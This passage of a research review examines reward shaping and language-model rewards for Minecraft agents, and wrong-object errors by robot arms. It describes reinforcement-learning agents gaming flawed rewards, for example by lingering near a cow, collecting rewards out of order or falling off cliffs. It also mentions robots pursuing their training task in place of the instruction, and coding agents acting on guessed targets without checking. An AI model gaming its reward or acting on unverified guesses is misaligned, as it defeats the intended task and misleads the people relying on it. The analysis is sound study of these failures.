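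Jiang and Lu's agents did learn to milk. COPL succeeded in 77.0% of episodes, and three comparison policies trained with the same focal reward succeeded in 68.0% to 73.5%. This is probably because the focal reward was usually too small to make waiting worthwhile. In the closest of the three frames described above, it was 0.071, or about 0.36 points per step after multiplying by 5, while the agent loses about 1 point for each step of delay. An agent that tries "use" as soon as the cow is within reach may never get to a position where waiting is better.

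The weight of 5 matters a lot. The threshold for $f$ is 1 divided by the weight, so at a weight of 50 it would be only 0.02, and the agent would do better to wait in all three frames. At a weight of 0.5 it would be 2, far above anything the focal reward can reach. Jiang and Lu tried all three weights on hunting cows and sheep, and 5 worked best. The worse result at 50 fits this calculation, although very large rewards can disrupt training in other ways. At 0.5, the focal reward may have been too weak to guide the agent.

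### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

There is a way to reward progress without creating this conflict. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a shaping reward of a particular form never changes which policies are optimal. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives every state a number, for example a higher one the closer the agent is to a cow. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives

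$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it by moving back. Over an episode, everything cancels except the potential at the start and at the end:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent can't influence. As Huang and colleagues summarise the proof, shaping changes the value of each action by an amount that depends only on the state. All actions in a state therefore shift by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

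For the agent in front of the cow, let the potential be $\Phi$. Milking now is worth $100 - \Phi$, because the episode ends and the potential drops to zero. Waiting a step in the same position and then milking is worth

$$(0.99\,\Phi - \Phi) + 0.99\,(100 - \Phi) = 99 - \Phi$$

That is exactly 1 point less, the same loss from delay as with no shaping, so no choice of weight can make waiting worthwhile.

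But the theorem is only about which policies are optimal and doesn't guarantee that an agent will find one. A potential that is high near the wrong animal would still send the agent there first, and the agent might take a long time to learn to go elsewhere. Shaping also doesn't fix faults in the original reward. If a mooshroom's milk passes the success check, it will still pass after shaping.

Fan and colleagues' experiments show how large the difference between optimal and learnable can be. To stop agents from staring at stationary objects, they tried rewarding the change in MineCLIP's score instead of the score itself:

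$$r_t = P_{G,t} - P_{G,t-1}$$

This reward is close to the potential-based form, but it leaves out $\gamma$, and the score depends on the last 16 frames, not just the current state. They report that it worked better for stationary objects. But on the cow task, agents trained this way succeeded in 7.6% of episodes, compared with 64.5% for those trained on the score itself.

One explanation is noise. A small error in the score matters little when the agent receives the score itself, but when the agent receives the difference between two nearly equal scores, the errors may be larger than the real change. Jiang and Lu suggest that this is why a difference version of their focal reward also did badly. However, the success rates they print for it are identical, down to the margins of error, to those of an unrelated method in another of their tables. This looks like a copying mistake, so their result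 can't settle the question.

### Rewards for things that did not happen

The rewards so far have been for real progress, such as standing in front of a cow, but a model that scores images can also reward progress the agent hasn't made. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, agents fighting spiders succeeded 47.8% of the time without reward shaping and 0.0% of the time with scores from OpenAI's original CLIP model. That model had learned to match photographs with captions but had not seen the team's Minecraft videos. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's creatures look too unlike real ones, so the scores misled the agent.

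Huang and colleagues count a reward as a false positive whenever the agent gets it without having done what the instruction asked. By that definition, any reward for standing next to an unmilked cow is a false positive for "milk a cow", even if the designer intended it as encouragement.

Their target is cosine similarity, a common way of scoring how well a video matches a sentence. A model turns each into a list of numbers, and the score is high if the two lists point in nearly the same direction. Huang and colleagues identify two weaknesses:

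- The score can depend too much on shared words. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word, so their lists of numbers may be close together even though the outcomes are quite different. "Milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" have the same problem.
- The score can be high for a task that the agent has only partly done, or done in the wrong order. If the instruction is "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", the agent may get credit for picking up the tool and never fix anything.

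To check that models do this, Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of videos and instructions and altered them so they no longer matched. They reversed the video, put "do not" in front of the instruction, swapped two steps, or removed a step. The models still gave these pairs high scores, even though Huang and colleagues had included similar mismatched pairs in their training as examples to reject.

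MineCLIP comes in two versions. One averages its 16 frames, so it gives a clip the same score when played backwards and cannot distinguish an agent walking up to a cow from one walking away. The other processes the frames in sequence. Agents trained with the averaging version milked the cow in 6.5% of episodes, compared with 64.5% for agents trained with the other. This fits Huang and colleagues' argument, but the averaging version did better on some tasks, including fighting zombies (72.3% against 47.3%).

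### Worse than no extra reward

Huang and colleagues then trained agents in three games: Crafter; *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very few rewards; and a Minigrid task in which the agent has to touch objects in a set order. They gave each agent a written walkthrough and tested two image-and-text reward models, Pixl2R, which looks at only the latest frame, and ELLM-, which looks at a series of frames. For comparison, they trained agents with DEIR, which ignores the walkthrough and rewards the agent for seeing new things. The scores below combine success rates across all the steps of each game, and higher is better:

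| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Both reward models did worse than DEIR in every game. More surprisingly, in Minigrid and Crafter, agents with a walkthrough and either model to check their progress also did clearly worse than agents with no added reward.

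One reason is the way these systems move through the instructions. At each step, the agent receives the similarity score for the current instruction. Once these scores reach a total cap of 2.0, the system moves on to the next instruction, whether or not the agent has done the current one. An agent could therefore get through an instruction by spending enough time doing something vaguely similar. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards over large areas of the screen, including while falling off cliffs.

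Testing a reward model on a fixed set of videos may not reveal the problem. On Huang and colleagues' Crafter test set, 98% of the pairs that one model accepted were correct, but agents trained with that model still did badly. An agent in training produces situations that nobody thought to include in the test set, and it returns to whichever ones earn it a reward.

The Crafter result is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Crafter rewards players for adapting to events, but the walkthrough was a fixed list of steps toward mining a diamond and had no instructions for when a zombie attacks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that following it held agents back, and it would have done so even with a perfect reward model.

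### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Huang and colleagues argue that wrongly given rewards do more harm than missing ones. To isolate the effect, they replaced the reward model in *Montezuma's Revenge* with programs that read the agent's true position from the game. In one comparison, they removed some of the correct rewards for one group of agents. For another group, they kept all the correct rewards but added small ones at wrong places on the map. The second group did worse. However, removing a given percentage of the correct rewards isn't the same amount of error as adding wrong ones to that percentage of the map, so this comparison can't show which kind of error is worse when the amounts are equal.

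A second experiment, covering three rooms of the game, is more informative. Some agents also received a novelty bonus, another reward for seeing new things. The "learning" column is higher for agents that learned faster:

| Reward added to the game's own | Learning | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | all failed | 0% |
| Correct rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and correct rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
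| Novelty bonus and rewards for near misses | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty bonus and rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

In the "near misses" experiment, the agent got a small reward for coming within a certain distance of each target. Of these experiments, this is the closest to rewarding an agent for approaching a cow. An agent falling off a cliff could pass close enough to a target to get the reward. When agents could earn rewards in any order, they kept walking toward the exit door, the target of the final instruction, without first getting the key that opens it.

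Huang and colleagues treat the novelty bonus alone as the extreme case of false negatives, because the agent then gets no reward for following instructions. Losing all the correct rewards only lowered the learning measure from 0.608 to 0.550, whereas rewarding near misses lowered it to 0.183.

False negatives did little harm only because the novelty bonus gave the agents another way to find the exit. Without the bonus, agents with the correct rewards always reached the exit and agents with no added reward never did. A novelty reward isn't always enough in Minecraft. Jiang and Lu tried one for hunting and got success rates of 3.5% for cows, 28.8% for sheep, 0.3% for pigs and 4.8% for chickens. For a task like that, a designer who removes a flawed shaping reward may end up with an agent that learns nothing.

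The novelty bonus even scored higher than the correct rewards alone, 0.550 to 0.287. The walkthrough's route took agents down a ladder and along a conveyor belt, while agents exploring freely found that they could jump straight to a rope. So a reward for following instructions, even when given correctly, can slow an agent down if the instructions don't describe the best way to do the task.

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that treats the added reward as an estimate of how much the agent will earn from a given state. If the estimate is too low, the error has an upper limit that depends only on the states an ideal agent would visit. If the estimate is too high somewhere, the limit also depends on the states the actual agent visits. The agent is drawn to the overestimated states and visits them more, so the error can build up. This describes well how an agent might get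 stuck watching a cow. But the proof compares upper limits on the error, so it can't show that a particular false positive will do more damage than a particular false negative.

### Paying once

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, changes the reward in two ways. The agent no longer gets a similarity score at every step. It gets a single reward when the score first passes a high threshold, set so that about 90% of correct examples would pass. Then the system moves on to the next instruction. The second change reduces the reward for an instruction that the model thinks the agent is fulfilling all the time:

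$$r = \max\left(\mathbb{1}[p(l_k \mid \tau) \geq \hat{q}] - p(l_k),\, 0\right)$$

Here $p(l_k \mid \tau)$ is the score for instruction $l_k$ given the agent's recent behaviour $\tau$, and $\hat{q}$ is the threshold. The term $p(l_k)$ is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the score passed $\hat{q}$. If the score for "climbing the ladder" passed the threshold on 30% of those steps, the reward for that instruction would be 0.7 instead of 1.

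The first change directly addresses waiting, because an agent can't collect a one-off reward twice. The second would also make staring less rewarding, since an agent that kept looking at a cow would raise $p(l_k)$ and reduce its later rewards.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEIR alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
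| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BiMI roughly tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid, from 12.4 to 37.5, but lowered it in Crafter from 9.40 to 7.95. ELLM- also improved in Minigrid and got worse in Crafter. The one-off reward by itself had slightly raised the Crafter scores, so the second change, which reduces the reward for anything the agent does often, caused the drops. It reduces the reward whether the repetition is suspicious or necessary, and players in Crafter have to drink water repeatedly to survive.

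The repaired models improved less over DEIR alone than over the unrepaired models. Adding BiMI to DEIR helped a lot in *Montezuma's Revenge* and hardly at all in Minigrid. In Crafter, the best combination scored 13.1, below the 16.8 that agents scored with no added reward. The repair made the language-based rewards much less harmful, but they were clearly useful in only one of the three games.

Other researchers have kept the reward unchanged and tried to make the agent depend on it less. Huang and colleagues cite FuRL, a 2024 method by Yuwei Fu and colleagues, which trains a second policy to explore alongside the one that pursues the model's rewards. The exploring policy can help the agent escape a place where it collects rewards without making progress.

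The most encouraging result came from Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), they trained agents using only a CLIP model's judgement of whether the agents had reached the goal. The agents had to find, lift or move objects in a simulated house, or open apps on simulated Android phones. As training went on, the true reward rose along with the model's, even though the agents never had access to it. The researchers saw no reward hacking, by which they mean the true reward falling while the model's reward keeps rising.

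Their agents might have fared better than Huang and colleagues' for several reasons. The reward was 1 if the score passed a threshold and 0 otherwise, and receiving it ended the episode. An agent therefore gained nothing by standing around, because it could collect the reward only once and later rewards were worth less. Their largest model also had 1.4 billion parameters, and they found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and better agents.

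However, ending the episode doesn't prevent false positives. If the model wrongly decides that the agent has succeeded, the agent gets the full reward without finishing the task. Baumli and colleagues found a persistent gap between the model's reward and the true one, which they attributed to the model's mistakes. They limit their finding to the amount of training they gave the agents, and more training could have taught the agents to exploit those mistakes.

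Baumli and colleagues also found that agents on the phones did better when the model compared the screen with the goal "Screenshot of [the app] on Android" than with "Open [the app]". They suggest that this is because CLIP learned from image captions, which usually describe what is in a picture rather than what someone should do. A picture of a cow matches the instruction "Milk a cow" fairly well whether or not anyone has milked the cow, while a description of the finished task would have to mention the full bucket.

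## How often do agents take the wrong item, and is the gap to blame?

Jiang and Lu provide the best available count of wrong items. They gave their agents new instructions in scenes that also contained something else the agents could get with the same tool, and the agents often took the wrong item. The gap is probably not the main cause, because the agents also made such mistakes on tasks with no gap, and they learned to milk cows fairly well despite the gap in that task.

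### Four new instructions

After training agents on the four harvest instructions, Jiang and Lu tested them, without further training, on four instructions about other objects:

| Instruction | Success item | Distraction item | Tool | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "harvest water" | bucket of water | bucket of milk | bucket | river |
| "shear a mushroom cow" | mushroom | wool | shears | plains |
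| "collect sand" | sand | dirt | diamond shovel | river |
| "collect dirt" | dirt | sand | diamond shovel | river |

Every scene had a cow, a sheep and a mushroom cow (another name for a mooshroom) nearby, and the agent had 200 steps. Taking the distraction item ended the episode without a reward, so an agent that filled its bucket with milk couldn't empty it and go to the river.

The policies that Jiang and Lu trained differ only in how they receive the task:

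- COPL receives the map that marks where the target object probably is.
- The target-text policy receives MineCLIP's encoding of the object's name, such as "water".
- The full-text policy receives MineCLIP's encoding of the whole instruction, such as "harvest water".
- The number-only policy receives a code for which of the four training tasks it has to do. It has no code for a new task, so Jiang and Lu couldn't test it on the new instructions.

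All four learned by trial and error with the same focal reward for approaching the target. Jiang and Lu trained four models of each kind from different random starting points and ran each for 100 episodes per instruction, so every figure for these policies comes from 400 episodes.

Jiang and Lu also tested STEVE-1, but only as a reference point, because its training and data were so different from theirs. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, in *STEVE-1* (2023), started with a model that had learned to imitate players from 70,000 hours of Minecraft video. They trained it to reach goals, where each goal was MineCLIP's encoding of a 16-frame clip from later in the same recording. A second, much smaller model converts text prompts into such encodings. This training used no rewards or success checks, so STEVE-1 never learned from a mismatch between an instruction and the item that earned a reward.

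### Success and precision

The success rate is the share of all episodes in which the agent gets the success item. Precision covers only the episodes in which it gets either that item or the distraction item, and is the share in which it gets the right one. Each cell below gives the success rate and then the precision:

| Instruction | COPL | Target text | Full text | STEVE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
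| "harvest water" | 46.5% / 55.8% | 25.8% / 31.8% | 25.8% / 28.5% | 21.0% / 91.3% |
| "shear a mushroom cow" | 38.8% / 74.8% | 29.0% / 56.3% | 31.3% / 48.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| "collect sand" | 24.0% / 70.5% | 2.5% / 10.5% | 3.5% / 14.3% | 11.0% / 12.0% |
| "collect dirt" | 54.0% / 95.3% | 9.5% / 57.8% | 18.3% / 60.8% | 75.0% / 98.6% |
| Average | 40.8% / 74.1% | 16.7% / 39.3% | 19.7% / 38.1% | 26.8% / 50.5% |

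COPL did better than both text policies on every new instruction, by either measure. It had almost no advantage on the training instructions, where it averaged 75.6%, the target-text policy 73.2% and the full-text policy 70.4%. The text policies had therefore learned the skills about as well as COPL, but applied them less well to new objects.

The four models differ widely on some of these averages. The target-text policy's precision on dirt has a spread of 43 percentage points, and COPL's on sand has one of 31. The water figures have spreads of only 3 to 12 points, so they are the best ones to examine closely.

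### What happened to the bucket

If an agent gets at most one of the two items per episode, its success rate and precision are enough to work out how often it took the wrong one. Let $s$ be the number of successes per 100 episodes and $p$ the precision as a fraction. The agent took one of the two items in $s/p$ episodes, so

$$\text{wrong item} = \frac{s}{p} - s, \qquad \text{neither} = 100 - \frac{s}{p}$$

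For the target-text policy, $25.8 / 0.318$ is about 81. It took water in about 26 of those 81 episodes and milk in the other 55. The same calculation for each policy gives:

| Per 100 episodes of "harvest water" | Water | Milk | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPL | 47 | 37 | 17 |
| Target text | 26 | 55 | 19 |
| Full text | 26 | 65 | 9 |
| STEVE-1 | 21 | 2 | 77 |

(COPL's row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

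The first three rows are approximations because the published precision is an average over four models, and a model that took few items counts as much as one that took many. Suppose one model takes 20 items and gets 10 right, while another takes 40 and gets all 40 right. Their average precision is 75%, but together they were right 50 times out of 60, or 83%. STEVE-1's row is not an approximation because Jiang and Lu tested only one model, and 21 out of 23 is 91.3%.

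Comparing the agents requires both precision and success rate. STEVE-1 looks like the best water collector by a wide margin if only precision is counted, but it collected nothing in 77 episodes. The two text policies look identical by success rate, but the full-text policy took milk about ten more times per 100 episodes. A success rate of 21% or 26% could describe an agent that rarely does anything or one that usually does the wrong thing.

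Which policy is better depends on how much harm a wrong item does. COPL is the better choice for someone who only wants water, but someone whose farm would suffer from unwanted milking might prefer STEVE-1, which made that mistake in 2 episodes compared with COPL's 37.

"Neither" can also cover other mistakes. Milk is the only wrong item counted in the water task, so an agent that killed a sheep, picked up the mutton and then ran out of time would be recorded as "neither", the same as an agent that stood still.

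### Wrong kills

Jiang and Lu ran a similar test with hunting, where there is no gap. They trained agents to hunt cows, sheep, pigs and chickens, then told them to hunt llamas, horses, spiders and mushroom cows. All four new animals were present each time, and any kill ended the episode. Precision here is the share of kills that were of the right animal:

| Instruction | COPL | Target text | Full text | STEVE-1 |
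|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hunt a llama" | 88.8% | 43.3% | 55.8% | 6.3% |
| "hunt a horse" | 89.8% | 13.3% | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| "hunt a spider" | 96.8% | 47.0% | 56.5% | 93.6% |
| "hunt a mushroom cow" | 97.0% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Average, as published | 93.1% | 41.5% | 42.3% | 29.0% |

An agent that ignored the instruction would average 25% precision across the four tasks, whichever animals it favoured. It would kill the same mix of animals whatever it was told, so its four precisions would add up to 100%. If half its kills were spiders, for example, its precision would be 50% on the spider task, and its precisions on the other three would add up to 50%. STEVE-1's average of 29.0% is close to this baseline. When told to hunt a llama, it killed 2 llamas and 30 other animals. Jiang and Lu suspect that its base model had a strong tendency to kill spiders, which would explain why it did so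 well on the spider task.

The text policies did better than the baseline but still killed the wrong animal more often than the right one. The full-text policy's published average of 42.3% may be too high. It matches the average for the llama, horse and spider alone, so it seems to leave out the 0.0% for the mushroom cow, perhaps because the agents killed nothing in that task. Including the zero would lower the average to 31.8%.

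Agents can pick the wrong target more than half the time even when there is no gap. Part of the problem may be that these text policies never properly learned to hunt, since they averaged only about 16% success on the animals they had trained on, compared with COPL's 50.0%.

COPL's precision was 93.1% in hunting and 74.1% in harvesting, probably because it could do well in harvest training without relying much on its map, but not in hunting training. In the hunting scenes, all four training animals were present and the agent always had a sword, so it could identify the right animal only from the instruction. In the harvest scenes, the tool and the landscape together were enough to identify the task.

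### Does the gap explain the errors?

If the gap made tasks hard, the training instructions with a gap should have lower success rates. They do:

| Training instruction | Gap between named object and success item? | COPL | Target text | Full text | Number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "milk a cow" | yes | 77.0% | 68.0% | 73.5% | 69.5% |
| "shear a sheep" | yes | 55.5% | 54.5% | 53.0% | 55.0% |
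| "harvest a flower" | no | 85.5% | 86.5% | 81.5% | 80.3% |
| "harvest leaves" | no | 84.5% | 83.7% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

But the last column is strong evidence that the words aren't responsible. The number-only policy receives no words, so no noun can mislead it, yet it shows the same pattern, with success rates close to those of the policies that read text. Something about the tasks must make the animal ones harder. The obvious candidate is that cows and sheep move around, while flowers and leaves don't.

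Results on the new instructions don't fit the gap explanation either. Of the four, only "shear a mushroom cow" has a clear gap, since the instruction names an animal and the success item is a mushroom. In "collect sand" and "collect dirt", the named object is the success item, and in "harvest water" the success item is the named water in a bucket. If the gap caused most of the errors, precision should be lowest on the mushroom cow. Instead, all three policies that Jiang and Lu trained had higher precision on the mushroom cow than on water or sand. The scenes differ in other ways, so the gap may still have some effect, but it can't be large enough to dominate the results.

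Habit better explains the milk. During training, an agent with a bucket was always on a plain with a cow, and it could earn the reward by using the bucket on the cow. The water test gave it the same bucket and another cow. An agent that had learned "if I have a bucket, find a cow" would do exactly what the text policies did. The scene also made milk easy to find, because a mushroom cow gives milk too. The wool in the mushroom-cow test also fits this explanation, since the agents had used shears on sheep throughout training.

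Habit doesn't explain the errors with sand and dirt, because none of the training tasks used a shovel. The two tasks do allow a useful comparison, though. They have the same landscape, animals, tool and time limit, and only the instruction and the check differ. An agent that ignored the instruction would dig up the same mix of sand and dirt in both, so its two precisions would add up to 100%. The actual totals are:

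| Policy | Precision on sand plus precision on dirt |
|---|---|
| COPL | 165.8% |
| STEVE-1 | 110.6% |
| Full text | 75.1% |
| Target text | 68.3% |

COPL clearly responded to the instruction. STEVE-1 hardly did. It dug up dirt in about 81 of 100 episodes when told to collect sand, and in 75 when told to collect dirt. A total below 100% would mean the text policies tended to do the opposite of what they were told, but this is more likely noise, given the small number of items they collected and the differences between models. There is no sign that the noun steered them toward the right material, and they may just have taken whatever was easiest to dig.

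These figures could understate the effect of the gap. An agent misled by the word "cow" in "milk a cow" would probably do something else to the cow, such as kill it and end up with beef. The published precision covers only the four new instructions and their distraction items, none of which is beef or leather. Between 23% and 32% of the attempts at "milk a cow" failed, and Jiang and Lu don't break those failures down. Some could be errors of this kind, though the number-only policy failed about as often as the others.

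### What happens when the words change

The most direct test of the gap would change only an instruction's wording. Jiang and Lu came close to this while looking for prompts that worked with STEVE-1. They report that "collect milk", "collect wool" and "collect mushroom" did not work, so they used "milk a cow" and "shear a sheep" instead. With those prompts, STEVE-1 succeeded in 2% and 7% of episodes, respectively.

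These results don't show that STEVE-1 does better when the prompt names the animal, because the paper gives no success rates for the rejected prompts. For milk, the prompt that was kept succeeded only 2% of the time, so even if "collect milk" had failed 100 times out of 100, the difference would be two episodes. For wool, the difference would be a more convincing seven episodes if "collect wool" had been run as many times and always failed. For the mushroom cow, STEVE-1 got 0% even with the prompt that was kept, so the rejected prompt could not have done worse.

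STEVE-1 may also have failed at milking for reasons unrelated to words. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *GROOT* that both STEVE-1 and their own agent had trouble recognising items such as buckets in the row of slots at the bottom of the screen, and so often failed to switch to the right one. This should matter less when the agent carries only a bucket. Jiang and Lu also had to translate STEVE-1's actions into those of a different simulator, and it may have lost some of its skill in the process.

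They did measure the effect of changing a verb. The animal, the scene and the check stayed the same:

| Verb in the prompt | Cow | Sheep | Pig | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" | 6% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| "combat" | 0% | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| "hunt" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

"Kill a sheep" and "hunt a sheep" name the same animal, and neither has a gap, but STEVE-1 succeeded 14% of the time with one and never with the other. Volovikova and colleagues found that replacing an object's direct name with a synonym also made tasks harder for agents. So if an agent did worse with "get milk" than with "milk a cow", it might be because it had rarely come across the phrase "get milk".

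Lifshitz and colleagues came closer to the needed comparison, although they were studying prompt length rather than gaps. In Minecraft, players get seeds by breaking grass, so "collect seeds" names the product but not the thing to approach. STEVE-1 collected 3.3 times as many seeds with a longer prompt that began with "break tall grass, break grass" and then mentioned seeds.

Naming the grass may have helped, but longer prompts also helped when there was no missing source to add. "Chop a tree" already names the tree, and a longer version produced 1.6 times as much wood. The longer dirt prompt expanded "get dirt" into a string of phrases that all meant roughly the same thing. The paper describes the improvement as twofold, but its table shows an average of 9.2 pieces of dirt with the short prompt and 26.7 with the long one, which is 2.9 times as many. If 2.9 is right, the improvement for seeds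 is hardly larger than the one for dirt, and prompt length alone could account for most of it.

STEVE-1 also chooses wrong targets when the instruction is a video clip instead of text. Lifshitz and colleagues report that after seeing a clip of someone punching a cow, it may run to the nearest animal and punch that. In a separate test, they showed it a clip of seeds being collected and ran ten episodes. It got seeds in five and dirt in nine.

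### Newer Minecraft agents

There don't appear to be any published figures from 2025 or 2026 for how often a Minecraft agent takes the wrong item on a task with a gap. Most studies report only success rates.

In one of the benchmark tasks in *ROCKET-1* (2024), the agent has to kill a sheep in the fenced area on the right, and killing one on the left counts as a failure. The results combine killing the wrong sheep with killing no sheep, so we can't tell which failure was more common. STEVE-1 had an average success rate of 19% across the benchmark's 12 tasks. *ROCKET-2* (2025) uses the same benchmark and also reports success rates, which were below 20% on most tasks for STEVE-1 and GROOT.

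Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, trained an agent by trial and error on about 100,000 Minecraft tasks and raised its average success rate from 7% to 28%. The agent is given a picture with the target object marked, and the program rewards the agent when it detects a change in that object. The object the agent is meant to approach is therefore the same one used to check success, so there is no gap to study.

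*MineNPC-Task* (2026) sorts failures into types. Eight people gave a Minecraft assistant 44 tasks, and the recorded problems included 24 code or execution failures, 10 missing or misused tools, 7 misunderstandings of context and 6 failures to work out what phrases like "the block I'm looking at" referred to. Several of these could have led the assistant to take the wrong item, but the paper has no separate category for that error.

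The closest recent figures come from *Attacca* (Seo and Yoon, 2026), which tests agents on mining, hunting and placing blocks at a target. The target starts out of view, and other kinds of object are present. The main measure is "clean success", the share of episodes in which the agent achieves the goal without interacting with any object of the wrong class. *Attacca* also reports "interaction precision", which reflects how well an agent keeps its interactions to the right class. Both measures concern the object the agent acts on, not the item it ends up with.

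Their own agent, which receives a picture of the target, had clean success rates of 39.0% for mining, 47.5% for hunting and 47.0% for placing. These were 1.7 to 2.4 times the best results among the agents they compared it with. Two of those agents take text, and Seo and Yoon trained both further on the same demonstrations:

| Agent | Mining: clean success | Mining: precision | Hunting: clean success | Hunting: precision |
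|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | 0.5% | 9.1% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 8.0% | 72.7% | 16.5% | 46.8% |

In mining, both agents almost always failed to get a clean success, but they again behaved very differently. When they interacted with a block, JARVIS-VLA, which is built from a vision-language model, mostly chose the right kind, while STEVE-1 mostly chose the wrong kind. The tasks name the thing the agent has to act on, so these wrong interactions are also errors without a gap.

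### An experiment that could settle it

Nobody seems to have published a proper test, which would keep the scene, the tool and the success check the same and change only whether the instruction names the source or the product.

For example, an agent could start with an empty bucket on a riverbank, with a cow nearby, and pass if it gets a bucket of milk. It would receive one of these instructions:

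| Instruction | What it leaves the agent to infer |
|---|---|
| "milk a cow" | that the result should be a bucket of milk |
| "get milk" | that it has to go to a cow |
| "get milk from a cow" | neither of these |

If the gap between the named object and the success item causes errors, the agent should take more wrong items with "milk a cow" than with "get milk from a cow". If the harder step is working out what to approach, "get milk" should be worst. If the agent acts out of habit, the wording should make little difference. The researchers would need to record everything the agent picks up, including beef, leather and water, and count the episodes in which it gets nothing.

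Of the policies Jiang and Lu trained, only the full-text one could show an effect. For COPL, GPT-4 would presumably name the cow as the target for all three instructions, so the map would not change. The target-text policy would receive the same word.

The training would have to include water tasks in the same place with the same bucket, so that the agent couldn't identify the task from its surroundings. The exact test phrases should also be new to the agent, because with enough practice it can learn any fixed phrase as a label, as the number-only policy learned its codes, regardless of what the words mean.

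"Milk a cow" and "get milk" also have different verbs, and the results for "kill" and "hunt" show how much changing the verb alone can matter. The researchers would need comparison pairs that change the verb but involve no gap, such as "harvest a flower" and "get a flower". They could attribute the difference between "milk a cow" and "get milk" to the gap only if it were larger than the difference within those pairs.

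*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied instructions in a similar way, giving agents that maintain software systems less and less information about which target the user meant. In runs where the agent acted, it acted on the wrong target 9.6% of the time with the most specific instructions and 75.1% with the least specific. In the logs, agents picked a plausible target from the context and went ahead without checking. A change in wording might have a much smaller effect in Minecraft, because anyone who knows the game can work out that "get milk" means finding a cow, whereas the coding agents couldn't be sure of recovering the information left out of their instructions.

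Detecting a rise in wrong items from 30% to 40% would take about 360 episodes per wording, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Jiang and Lu's 400 episodes per instruction would be enough if all four models behaved alike, but they didn't. Training more models and giving each of them every wording would help keep differences between models from being mistaken for an effect of the wording.

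## Do robots also take the wrong object when no gap exists?

Jiang and Lu's text policies often killed the wrong animal in hunting, where there is no gap, but they had barely learned to hunt. Robot arms make a better comparison because the best ones complete more than 90% of the tasks they trained on. In the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", the salad dressing is the object named, the one the gripper has to approach and the one that counts as success. Most of these robots also learn by copying demonstrations instead of earning rewards, so if one of those takes the soup instead, a shaping reward can't have caused the error.

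The robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model that can already relate pictures to text, then train it to reproduce movements that people have recorded.

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Its standard test repeats the training tasks with only tiny changes in where the objects start. A robot can therefore get a high score by repeating what it did in training, without following the instruction.

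### Asking for a different object

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, kept the LIBERO scenes but asked for something else that the robot could do there. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"), has four suites:

- CF-Spatial has 15 tasks with objects that were only part of the background in training.
- CF-Object has 10 tasks that ask for a different object from the one the robot learned to take in that scene.
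- CF-Long has 10 tasks with several steps and new targets.
- CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that were absent from the robot's LIBERO training ("out of distribution").

They measured the grounding rate, which is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object the instruction names, whether or not the robot completes the task. They called behaviour "faithful" if it followed the new instruction and "biased" if it followed the old training task. Each model had 50 trials per task:

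| Model | Touched instructed object | Touched training object | Completed instructed task | Completed training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A robot can touch both objects in one trial, so the first two columns can overlap. The last column shows that these robots weren't just clumsy, since OpenVLA-OFT completed a task nobody had asked for in 78.6% of trials. Some researchers would call this goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

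CF-Object is closest to the salad dressing example. There, OpenVLA-OFT touched the training object in 99.6% of trials and the instructed one in 2.0%. π0.5 touched the training object in 68.8% and the instructed one in 11.4%.

Newer models make the same mistake. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four, including NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and two models that also learn to predict video. When asked for another visible object within reach, the robots went for the original one in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials. On real robots, π0.5 did so in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

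### Taking away the instruction, then the object

If the scene is driving the behaviour, robots should still do well on the original tasks with no instruction at all. Fang and colleagues tested this and got the following success rates:

| Model, with no instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
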